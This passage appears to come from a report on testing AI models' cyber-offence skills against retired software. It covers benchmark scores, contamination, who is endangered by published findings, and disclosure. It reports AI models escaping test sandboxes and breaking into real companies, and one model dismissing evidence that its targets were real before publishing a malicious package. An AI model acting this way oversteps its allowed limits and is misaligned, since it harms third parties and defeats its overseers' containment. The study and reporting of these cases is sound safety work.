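The number of flaws found also depends on the number of attempts. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four different agent set-ups, the set-ups had similar success rates but solved different tasks. Together they reproduced 18.4% of the flaws, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. In AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 averaged 16.1% per attempt but found 28.2% of the flaws at least once in three attempts. An attacker or defender who can make many runs will therefore find more flaws than one would expect from an average score.

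Agents tested on CyberGym also found some zero-days by accident, which gives some indication of how often a weakness in an old version remains in the newest. While trying to reproduce old flaws, they produced 759 inputs that still crashed the program after its developers had patched the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues ran all 759 on the latest versions. Only 35 still caused a crash, and these revealed 9 separate zero-days, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

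The 35 inputs are less than 5% of the 759, but that isn't the share of flaws that survived. Many of the inputs may have triggered the same flaw, and a program can stop crashing on a particular input while the flaw remains. Testers therefore can't get a rate from this result to apply elsewhere.

The 25 zero-days from the open search (7 plus 22, minus the 4 that both models found) bring the total to 34. The introduction to the newest version of the CyberGym paper lists 10 accidental zero-days and 17 incomplete patches, while the detailed analysis lists 9 and 18. Both pairs add up to 27, so Wang and colleagues probably moved one case from one group to the other. The detailed count fits the total of 34 that they report, while the introduction's count would make it 35.

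The number of flaws isn't a good measure of danger, either. Of the 34 zero-days, 24 were null-pointer errors or stack overflows, and many of the overflows were probably caused by runaway nesting. Flaws like these usually crash a program without letting an attacker take it over, so a forecast of "34 zero-days" could make the danger seem much greater than it is.

### Old and new flaws in Firefox

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested one model on old and then current versions of Firefox. In late 2025, the company's Opus 4.5 model was close to solving all of CyberGym's tasks, so Anthropic built a harder test from past Firefox vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 reproduced "a high percentage" of them in older versions of the browser, though Ben Asher and colleagues don't give the figure.

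They weren't sure how far to trust this result, because some of the old flaws might have been in the model's training data, so they gave Opus 4.6 the current version of Firefox. It reported its first flaw after twenty minutes and found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Those 14 are equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws that Mozilla fixed in 2025.

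Opus 4.6 succeeded on both old and new Firefox flaws, but we can't tell from one model how strong the link is. A weaker model might also have reproduced many old flaws and then found nothing in the current version. Without the percentage of old flaws Opus 4.6 reproduced, or any estimate of how many flaws it missed, nobody can calculate a rate for converting old-flaw scores into new finds.

Mythos Preview later found more than twelve times as many flaws in Firefox as Opus 4.6 had, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. On the weakly defended Firefox 147 test, Mythos Preview produced a full exploit in 72.4% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%. The test on the old version ranked the two models correctly, but it showed a gap of about 90-fold, compared with about twelvefold for flaws found. Exploiting a flaw and finding one are different skills, so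 there is no reason to expect the two ratios to match.

Some of the twelvefold rise, from 22 to 271, is probably due to better tools and a wider search rather than the change of model. Mozilla had tried AI analysis before and found that false alarms made it impractical. It says this changed completely with better harnesses, the software that lets a model write and run tests to check possible bugs. After receiving Anthropic's first reports, Mozilla built its own harness, and with it even Opus 4.6 found an "impressive amount" of further vulnerabilities.

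Sources also count the finds differently. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that the official Firefox 150 fix list credits Claude with only three CVE numbers, and infers that many of the 271 flaws were probably minor. Mozilla's own ratings are better evidence of severity, and they put 180 of the 271 at high severity. But a prediction of Mythos Preview's finds from its scores would have been right or wrong depending on whether the count used was 3, 180 or 271.

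### Has it crossed a danger threshold?

A model can be very good at finding flaws in current software and still be far from OpenAI's Critical level, which also requires exploiting them. For example, Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox and asked it to write exploits. After several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, it had succeeded in two cases, and only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox and some other defences.

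Ben Asher and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the gap between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long. Mythos Preview soon proved them right about weakly defended targets by scoring 72.4% on the Firefox 147 test. In ExploitGym, though, it lost most of its exploits when the testers switched on the targets' mitigations.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated company networks show how quickly a judgement about well-defended targets can go out of date. The institute has tested models on an easier network and a harder one, so its results give some idea of how long models take to progress from the first to the second. However, the networks aren't retired systems, and breaking into one takes more than exploiting a single program.

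The easier network, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and taking it over requires 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The AI Security Institute reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 was later the second model to finish the network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

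The harder network is Zero Energy, the hardened one that both Astra models solved. The institute published its results on 1 December.

| Model | Completed runs on Zero Energy | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All failed | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

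These results probably overstate how well the models would do against a real company. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more access at the start than intended. The network wasn't trivially easy, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run.

Success on the easier network was a poor guide to success on the harder one. GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, so a tester would have been wrong to assume that OpenAI's models could now defeat hardened networks. Sol's failures didn't show that such networks were safe either, because the model that followed it succeeded every time.

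Only about eight months passed between the first success on the weakly defended network and the published results on the hardened one. The real interval may be shorter, since OpenAI was already assessing GPT-6 Astra in the summer. The institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

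The institute had underestimated the pace before. It tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies that the length more than triples in eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the revised trend as well, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

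If evaluators with custom-built networks and early access to models find the pace this hard to forecast, a score on old software is unlikely to predict it better. The score can still serve as an early warning, because a model that starts beating weakly defended targets may have a successor that beats hardened ones within months. But one pair of networks is too little evidence to estimate how many months, and results from weakly defended networks may not apply to old programs.

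### Could the models have memorised the answers?

Contamination is a particular risk with old vulnerabilities. A model that has memorized a flaw's public patch can use it to locate the flaw, which can raise the model's score on the old program without making it any better at finding flaws that nobody has described.

Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in CyberGym by comparing each model's results on flaws made public before and after its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. If models were relying on memory, they should do worse on the later flaws. The comparison covers the four models that each had more than 50 flaws made public after their cutoff.

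| Model | Flaws from before the cutoff | Flaws from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has a limited effect. They add that the reasoning needed to write a working proof of concept isn't usually public, so a model can't simply recall it.

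The comparison rules out a very large effect across all the models, but not a moderate one. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 8 of 142 attempts on new flaws, so its true success rate on them could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 11%. Its score on old flaws could therefore be anywhere from about three times too high to not inflated at all.

Without descriptions, GPT-4.1 found 5 of the 142 newer flaws, or 3.5%, the same as its rate on the whole benchmark. This is somewhat reassuring, because memory should matter more when no description is given, since a model that remembered it would have a big advantage. With only five successes, though, the match could be a coincidence.

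These results also come from models released in 2025. The newest flaw in CyberGym became public in April 2025, so a model trained on data from 2026 may have seen descriptions of every flaw in the benchmark. Researchers could not repeat the comparison with such a model, because every flaw would predate its training cutoff.

One estimate of leakage comes from a different test, InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag challenges at roughly high-school level. According to the SWE-Test paper by Shi and colleagues, *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a leading model had a solution-leakage rate of about 14% on this test, which presumably means the model gave signs of already knowing the solution to about one challenge in seven. Shi and colleagues attribute the leakage to the test's age and its likely presence in the training data.

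A 14% leakage rate distorts a low score more than a high one. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a model solves 14 of them purely from memory. If it solves 95 in total, it solved 81 of the other 86 (94%) by itself, so the leak hardly changed its score. If it solves 20 in total, it solved 6 of the other 86 (7%) by itself, so the leak nearly tripled its score.

InterCode-CTF is an example of the high-scoring case, since *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) had reported a score of 95% on it by December 2024. By then, contamination was a smaller problem than the test being too easy to distinguish good models from each other. Contamination is more likely to mislead when a test is still hard, which is also when evaluators most want to use it.

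The 14% figure probably doesn't apply to old vulnerabilities in real software. People publish step-by-step solutions to capture-the-flag challenges, and a challenge usually has one short answer. A public CVE entry may contain little more than a sentence about the flaw. But famous vulnerabilities in popular programs attract long technical write-ups, so leakage could be higher for those.

Memory can also help agents find known flaws that aren't part of the test. In Liu and colleagues' AgentCyberRange, agents sometimes reported real vulnerabilities that weren't on the answer list. Some were already publicly known, and others were zero-days, including one in a popular open-source AI program.

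Finding an unlisted zero-day is good evidence of skill, because the agent can't have taken it from the public record. An unlisted flaw that was already known is weaker evidence, because the agent may have remembered it rather than discovered it, and the result looks the same either way. Counting every real flaw that an agent reports can therefore give it credit for flaws it only remembered. Liu and colleagues count only the listed flaws in their main scores, which gives an agent no credit for any unlisted flaws it discovered itself.

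Contamination seems to have inflated the 2025 models' CyberGym scores only slightly, if at all, although GPT-4.1 may be an exception. GPT-6 Astra's recall of a known V8 flaw suggests that the effect could be larger for newer models.

Comparisons between model generations are the most likely to be distorted by memorized answers. Suppose a test uses flaws from early 2025, and the older model's training data end in 2024 while the newer model's end in 2026. Only the newer model could have seen the answers, so some of its improvement may come from memory. Two models with the same cutoff are easier to compare because both had the same chance to learn the answers, though one may still remember them better.

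### Errors in both directions

Even without contamination, an old target can make a model look more capable than it is, because retired software tends to have more unfixed flaws and fewer mitigations. This is one reason Forescout's 66 finds are hard to interpret.

Irregular's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which it sorted by difficulty, give a sense of how misleading easy targets can be.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
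|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol scored about the same on Easy and Hard challenges, but Astra did much worse on Hard ones. A tester who assumed Astra would follow Sol's pattern, and measured only its 63% on Easy challenges, would have overestimated its success on Hard ones by more than half. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, so their Easy scores would have been useless for predicting those results. As in ExploitGym, testers can't reliably use one model's results to correct the next model's score.

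A retired target can also lead testers to underestimate an agent, if the target is unfamiliar as well as weak. Suppose a tester gives an agent a program for a discontinued 1990s operating system. The agent may have seen little code for that system, and its usual tools may not run there. It could fail before it starts looking for a flaw. The same agent might do well on a current browser, because its training data contain a lot of modern browser code and its tools run normally.

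None of these studies tests this directly, but several show that an agent can easily fail for reasons that have little to do with its skill at finding flaws. In one CyberGym run, an agent lacked a program for viewing a file's raw contents and installed one, which may be impossible on a system whose makers disappeared twenty years ago. The o4-mini model scored poorly on CyberGym partly because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation.

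SWE-Test contains more extreme cases. Kimi-K2.6 solved 35.0% of the tasks with feedback in Claude Code, a widely used agent program, but 16.7% in its own maker's program and 3.7% in a third program, Terminus 2. Qwen3.7-Max solved 30.0% in Claude Code and none in Terminus 2. If a modern agent program can reduce a model's score to zero on modern software, an obsolete platform presumably can too.

Scores also vary with the type of program. Across seven models in SWE-Test, agents solved every task in one encryption library but only 6% of those in a program that reads database queries. In 82% of the attempts on that program, they never reached the relevant part of the code. An agent that struggles with one unfamiliar format may still be competent with another.

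Testers can greatly underestimate a model by giving it a poor set-up, as results on InterCode-CTF show. Turtayev and colleagues scored 95% using standard techniques, including better prompts, more tools and several attempts at each challenge. Earlier studies had reported 29% and 72%. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but Turtayev and colleagues concluded that testers were still failing to draw out much of what the models could do.

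An agent's failure is more informative on some retired targets than on others. If an agent with suitable tools and plenty of time can't reproduce a described flaw in last year's release of a familiar program, it probably can't exploit an unknown flaw in this year's release, which is a similar but harder task. A failure on a forgotten operating system doesn't support that conclusion, because the agent may find current software easier to exploit.

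## Who can be harmed by a result on a retired target?

A flaw that an AI system finds in a retired product can put four groups of people at risk, even though tests on retired software are supposed to endanger nobody. The first group still uses the product. The second uses its current version, which may have the same flaw. The third uses a different product that contains the same component, and the fourth owns a similar device from the same maker that nobody has checked for the flaw. The danger to each group depends on what the testers find and how much of it they publish.

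### People who still use the old product

Many products stay in use long after support ends. For *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices* (2021), Wang, Jiang and colleagues collected the names of 894 discontinued models from D-Link, TP-Link and Netgear. From June 2020 to May 2021, they searched for these models with ZoomEye, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Their last search found 2,166,088 active devices, 97% of which were routers or internet cameras. At least 293,478 were models that had been out of support for more than five years.

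These counts are approximate. When the researchers checked samples from ten models, only about 43% of the devices that ZoomEye listed were both active and the right model. They therefore kept only results where something still responded at the listed address, though it may not have been the old device. They may also have missed some devices, and they covered only three makers.

The number of active devices stayed steady throughout the study, apart from a jump when the researchers added more models. One possible reason is that people could still buy them. Amazon was selling 40 of D-Link's discontinued models.

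The researchers then looked for known vulnerabilities in D-Link's 433 discontinued models and found 294. People had discovered 182 of these (62%) after support ended, so most of those will probably never get a patch. Only 125 models (29%) had a known vulnerability, but they accounted for 1,172,443 of the 1,272,156 active D-Link devices (92%), probably because people look harder for flaws in popular products. The 92% may be a little high, since it counts every device of an affected model, including any whose owner installed a late patch.

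Flaws in these devices can also harm people who don't own one. An attacker who controls thousands of routers can make them all send traffic to one website until it stops working. Wang, Jiang and colleagues measured the connection speeds of 8,636 vulnerable devices and estimated that the devices could together send 2.79 terabits per second. That is more than twice the traffic that Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, sent in an attack on the French web host OVH.

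More recent counts cover PHP, the programming language behind most websites. *2,6 millones de hosts todavía corren PHP 7.4 sin soporte* (Blanco, 2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 ZoomEye found 2,650,830 servers that displayed version 7.4, which the PHP project stopped supporting in 2022. Only 796,916 displayed version 8.2, which still gets security fixes. *WordPress PHP Versions 2026* (Greenough, 2026) reports that 31% of sites built with WordPress, a popular website program, run an unsupported version of PHP. Some of these servers may be safer than they look, because other organisations sometimes patch old PHP versions.

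Attackers exploit flaws in unsupported products. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, but the catalogue doesn't show which versions will never get a fix. *Exploited & Unpatchable* (2026), a list from a company that tracks when support ends, tries to identify those versions. In early September it had 23 entries, covering 18 products.

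The list is short partly because the people who compile it are strict. In 2026 they checked about 98 pairs, each matching an exploited flaw to a retired version, and rejected roughly 88%, most often because the maker had quietly fixed the retired version. A retired product can therefore still get a patch, at least when attackers are already using the flaw.

Governments have started to treat unsupported equipment as a danger in itself. In February 2026, CISA, FBI and NCSC's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* warned that hackers working for governments exploit unsupported edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls between an organisation's network and the internet, and can use them to reach the supported systems behind them. An organisation can therefore be vulnerable because of one unsupported router, even if it keeps everything else up to date.

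A CISA directive, BOD 26-02, requires US federal civilian agencies to remove unsupported edge devices. Agencies have three months to list the devices, a year to replace those already out of support, and 18 months to deal with the rest, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. In 2025, CISA issued a narrower emergency order requiring agencies to disconnect unsupported Cisco firewalls during an attack campaign. The one-year deadline in BOD 26-02 falls in early 2027, so agencies may still be using some of these devices. The directive doesn't apply to companies, hospitals or households.

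### People who use the current version

In May 2017, a program called WannaCry spread from computer to computer, locking people's files and demanding a ransom. It used a flaw in the way Windows shares files over a network, which affected both supported versions and Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. Microsoft had released a fix for the supported versions two months before the outbreak, but many people hadn't installed it. After the outbreak began, Microsoft took the unusual step of patching XP too.

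The attack badly disrupted Britain's National Health Service. *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026) says that a "significant minority" of NHS systems ran XP, and that this contributed to the disruption. But if only a minority ran XP, much of the damage was probably to systems running newer versions of Windows. Anyone who had found the flaw behind the attack by testing an AI system on XP would also have found a flaw in then-current versions of Windows.

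Something similar happened in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, a pair of PHP flaws that let an attacker take control of a web server without logging in. Decipher's *Critical PHP Flaws Disclosed, Patches Out Now* (2026) reports that the flaws are said to affect both the current PHP 8 and versions as old as PHP 5.

Both flaws had been in the code for more than a decade. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found the bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they didn't seem exploitable. David (2026) gives a slightly different account in *Check Your PHP Version*, in which a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw and the fix then stalled for months. In 2026, researchers at Calif used AI to help turn the flaws into working exploits and reported them privately to PHP's maintainers.

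The maintainers planned to publish the details on 22 October, but someone leaked them two days early. *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reports that an exploit tool and a video of it in use were online before the fixes. Attackers had also begun trying to use the flaws by then. CISA gave federal agencies until 29 October to respond. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the extent of successful attacks was unclear. By 30 October, Whittaker judged that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass hacks.

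The PHP project released fixes only for versions 8.2 to 8.5. The 2.65 million servers displaying version 7.4 received no fix from the project, although attackers now knew about the flaws. Publishing a flaw that exists in both old and current versions can endanger users of both. Users of the current version are exposed until they install a patch, and users of the old version may stay exposed for as long as they use it.

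Android phones have had the same problem. In *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us*, Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues (2019) studied 2,470 vulnerabilities that Google had patched and concluded that many probably also existed in older versions of Android that no longer received patches.

### How likely is a finding to affect current software?

Suppose an AI system finds 50 flaws in an old release, and each has a 5% chance of being live, meaning that it still works against the current version. If the 50 findings are independent, the chance that at least one is live is:

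1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

A tester who reviews the findings one by one may consider each fairly safe to publish, but publishing all 50 would almost certainly expose users of the current version. Even a set of 14 would more likely than not include one that still works on that version.

Findings are rarely independent. An AI system may report the same underlying mistake several times. In CyberGym, the 35 inputs that still crashed the latest versions came from only 9 separate zero-days. A system may also find five flaws in one old file reader, and these are probably all gone if the developers later rewrote it, but may all remain if they kept it.

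In every row of the table, each of the 50 findings has a 5% chance of being live, so 2.5 are live on average. In the second row, the findings form ten groups of five, and the flaws in each group are either all live or all gone.

| How the 50 findings are related | Chance that at least one is live | Average number live, if any are |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 92% | 2.7 |
| Ten groups of five | 40% | 6.2 |
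| All live or all gone together | 5% | 50 |

When findings are related, publishing them is less likely to expose current users, but any exposure will involve more flaws at once. A tester who has published several batches without trouble may therefore just have been lucky.

Testers also don't know the true chance that a finding is live. Suppose it is the same for every finding and equally likely to be 1% or 9%, which averages 5%. At 1%, the chance that at least one of 50 independent findings is live is 39%, and at 9% it is 99%, so the overall chance is about 69%.

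The flaw lifetimes described earlier suggest that 5% is too low for many targets, although new mitigations or changes elsewhere in the program might have made some surviving flaws unexploitable. A tester with 50 findings in an old OpenSSL release, for example, should assume that some affect people today.

### People who use other products with the same component

Software makers often build their products partly from other people's code. Lee writes that even systems their owners believe are custom-built almost certainly contain common libraries. People can therefore be exposed to a flaw in an old network stack they have never heard of, as with the Siemens building controllers affected by the flaws Forescout found.

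A fix can take a long time to get from the component's developers to the products that contain it. Farhang and colleagues measured this delay for two sources of Android code, the Linux kernel and the chip maker Qualcomm. On average, Google published a fix for Android 325 days after the Linux developers had finished theirs, and 308 days after Qualcomm had. Phone owners may have waited longer, since the phone's maker also had to send out the update.

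Those delays date from 2015 to 2019, and Google may be faster now. But they show why users can still be at risk after the component is patched. Linux developers publish their fixes, so attackers could have studied one for most of a year while Android users waited for it.

This group is also the hardest for a tester to warn, because the developers of an open-source library may not know which companies copied their code ten years ago.

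### Owners of sibling models

Makers often reuse code across models, but may fix a flaw in only some of them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues took six flaws that D-Link had patched in at least one discontinued model, then searched the software of its other discontinued models for the same flaws. They found 97 cases, each a pairing of one flaw with one model. The table compares cases where the NVD listed the model as affected with cases where it didn't.

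| | Cases | Successfully patched |
|---|---|---|
| On the official list | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| Not on the list | 81 | 17 (21%) |
| All | 97 | 28 (29%) |

A tester who relied on the official list of models affected by a flaw would have missed 84% of the cases. The models missing from the list were also much less likely to have a working patch. Perhaps D-Link both patched and listed the models it had checked.

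Some owners had reason to think they were safe when they weren't. D-Link had patched one flaw in all 21 affected models, but the patch was incomplete in 17 of them and the flaw could still be exploited. A later update brought back another flaw that an earlier one had fixed. The researchers also bought a discontinued router and confirmed six vulnerabilities in it. The official lists for those flaws didn't include the router, even though exploits for it were already public.

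There may be many more siblings like these, because the researchers could unpack the software of only 149 of the 433 models. They also looked only at discontinued models, so their results don't show how often a flaw in a retired device also affects a device the maker still supports.

### What the testers release

A score alone is the safest result to publish. If a tester reports that an AI system broke into 31 of 50 old programs but doesn't name them, attackers learn almost nothing they can use. If the tester reports that it took over a particular old camera in half an hour, attackers learn that the camera is worth attacking, which is bad for the people who still use it and perhaps for owners of related models.

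A list of flaws can endanger all four groups, because attackers can use it to decide where to look in any product that shares the code. Other makers can also use it to check whether they have the same flaw, which they can't do with a score. Even a list of only the flaws that seem impossible to exploit may not be safe. The PHP bugs from 2024 seemed harmless, but two years later researchers with AI help had working exploits for them.

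A working exploit is most dangerous to people who still use the retired product, because it targets that software and they may never get a patch. Users of the current version are in less danger if newer mitigations stop the exploit, as they often did in ExploitGym, but the exploit could still save an attacker a lot of work. Owners of sibling models face a similar risk. Forescout has shown that experts can use AI to adapt an exploit from one industrial controller to another.

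An agent's full record contains everything it read and tried during the test, including any exploit it built, and may include flaws it noticed but didn't pursue. Agents in ExploitGym often broke in through a flaw other than the assigned one, so a record from a test on an old, patched flaw can contain a second flaw that is still exploitable. The record could be especially dangerous for users of current versions and of other products with the same component, because the tester may not realise the second flaw is there. It also shows how the agent carried out the attack, which another AI system might be able to repeat on a sibling model of the product.

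Testers can publish some of their data and hold back the rest. Wang, Jiang and colleagues said they would release their data on models and vulnerabilities but not the devices' internet addresses, to avoid helping attackers. Withholding the addresses probably protects owners only modestly, because the researchers got them from a commercial search engine and note that attackers use such engines too.

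An AI company's store of unpublished exploits could leak, as the PHP flaws did even though the people handling them had agreed on a release date.

### Would attackers find the flaws anyway?

The main argument for publishing is that attackers can already study old software. They can buy a discontinued router as easily as a researcher can, and nobody can take back the copies already sold. They also have many known flaws to choose from. Of the 294 D-Link vulnerabilities, 68 had published exploits but no CVE number. If 92% of the active devices already have a known vulnerability, one more may not make much difference.

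This argument is strongest for flaws that are already public. If an AI system reproduces a ten-year-old vulnerability that has a public exploit, publishing the result adds very little danger. The argument is weaker for zero-days and for exploits more powerful than the existing ones. Of the active D-Link devices, 518,936 had a known flaw rated high-risk. The other 753,000 or so had only less serious known flaws or none, so an exploit that gave an attacker full control could leave their owners much worse off.

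Cheap AI makes the argument somewhat stronger. Forescout's models found new flaws so cheaply that publishing one may not save a capable attacker much money. But the models needed help from experts, so publication would still help attackers without that expertise. It would also help attackers whose AI system refuses to assist them.

Another argument for publication is that it warns people to replace old products and presses makers to fix them. Makers sometimes respond. Microsoft patched XP, and D-Link released new software for 27 models after their support had ended. In the PHP case, publicity started a worldwide effort to install the fixes, which probably helped prevent mass hacks.

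It is less clear that warnings persuade people to give up old products. Greenough estimates that close to nine in ten WordPress sites ran unsupported PHP just after support for version 7.4 ended in 2022, compared with 31% now. So most site owners eventually moved to a supported version, though security warnings may not have been the reason. But the number of discontinued routers and cameras in use didn't fall during the ten months of the device study, even though many of their flaws were public. That is a short time, and new purchases may have hidden some replacements, but a household with a working router has little reason to read security reports about it.

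Other owners know about the danger but can't easily act on it. Lee points out that medical and industrial equipment is often certified only for a fixed set of software, which its owners can't simply change. He recommends separating such equipment from the rest of the network and filtering the traffic that reaches it. A hospital can do that without knowing the details of any particular flaw, so a general warning may help it nearly as much as a published exploit would, while helping attackers far less.

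## How are tests contained and findings disclosed when no patch will come?

Testers have to stop an AI agent from attacking anything outside the test, and then decide whom to tell about the flaws it finds. Disclosure is harder when the target is retired, because there may be nobody left to write a patch. Containment is no easier, since the target's age doesn't affect what else the agent can reach.

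### Keeping the agent inside the test

The OpenAI models that compromised Hugging Face escaped their isolated environment through a zero-day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The test was based on old flaws, but that didn't stop the models from using others.

After OpenAI disclosed that incident on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. It found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. All six were capture-the-flag challenges in environments run by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left internet access on.

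| Model | What it did | What it did when its targets seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, broke into a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public code registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems | Decided that it was in a simulation and carried on |
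| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment.

By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident with the same basic cause. In July it had called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In its September assessment, it judged the models' behaviour in all four cases misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The two explanations are compatible, since the open connection made the break-ins possible and better judgement by the models could have stopped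 them.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a tester who read the records of a thousand typical runs would probably have found nothing wrong. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Irregular was still running its own investigation at the end of July.

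Anthropic identified several precautions that might have prevented the incidents. Neither company had checked every route to the internet before the tests began, nobody was watching the runs as they happened, and the instructions set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. The tests depended heavily on containment because Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it gives its released models, in order to measure everything the models could do. It thinks those safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

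Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious runs. It promised to monitor test records continuously and to check its partners' systems more rigorously. It also signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, for an initial eight-week investigation. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents and interview staff, who are allowed to share confidential information.

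Other developers have had similar failures. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed a case involving its Gemini model, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

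Closing accidental connections wouldn't prevent every incident. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

A retired target could add to the confusion. An old router may contain the web address of its maker's update server, and somebody else may now own that address. An agent with an open connection could attack the new owner, believing the address was part of the exercise, much as Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its target's name.

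Testers commonly block all connections except the one to the AI model. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can find and repair flaws, ran every attempt this way. But the Hugging Face incident shows that a capable agent may find a flaw in the barrier, so testers also need to watch what the agent does.

### The usual sequence of disclosure

When a program still has a maintainer, whoever finds a flaw normally confirms it, reports it privately and sets a deadline. The maintainer writes a patch, users get some time to install it, and the finder then publishes the details.

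Anthropic followed the first steps with Mozilla. Three of its researchers confirmed the first Firefox flaw that Claude had found, then sent Mozilla a description and a proposed patch. By then, Claude had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked Anthropic to send all the findings at once, without confirming each one first.

People who find a software flaw typically give the maker 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces shorter limits for flaws the company reports on or after 1 January 2027.

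| Step | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a high-severity or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publish any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Refer an unanswered report to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publish full technical details after a patch is available | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publish a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic's main reason is that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so it may not stay secret for 90 days. For example, Google's AI and Anthropic's found the same flaw in the EDK II server firmware about four months apart. Anthropic also argues that models can now help write patches, so software makers should need less time. It will still agree on a longer schedule for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

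### When nobody will write the patch

In 2020, researchers found five new vulnerabilities in the DSL-2640B, a D-Link home router. D-Link announced it wouldn't fix them because it had stopped supporting the router in May 2013, as Wang and colleagues recount in their study of discontinued devices. Thousands of these routers were still online, and attackers have used malware to take over routers of this model and redirect their owners' web traffic.

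The finders could report the flaws, but they had no obvious way to make D-Link repair a product it had dropped seven years earlier. Once D-Link had refused, waiting 90 days before publishing would have served little purpose because no patch was coming. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, while most owners could only replace the router, restrict access to it or accept the risk.

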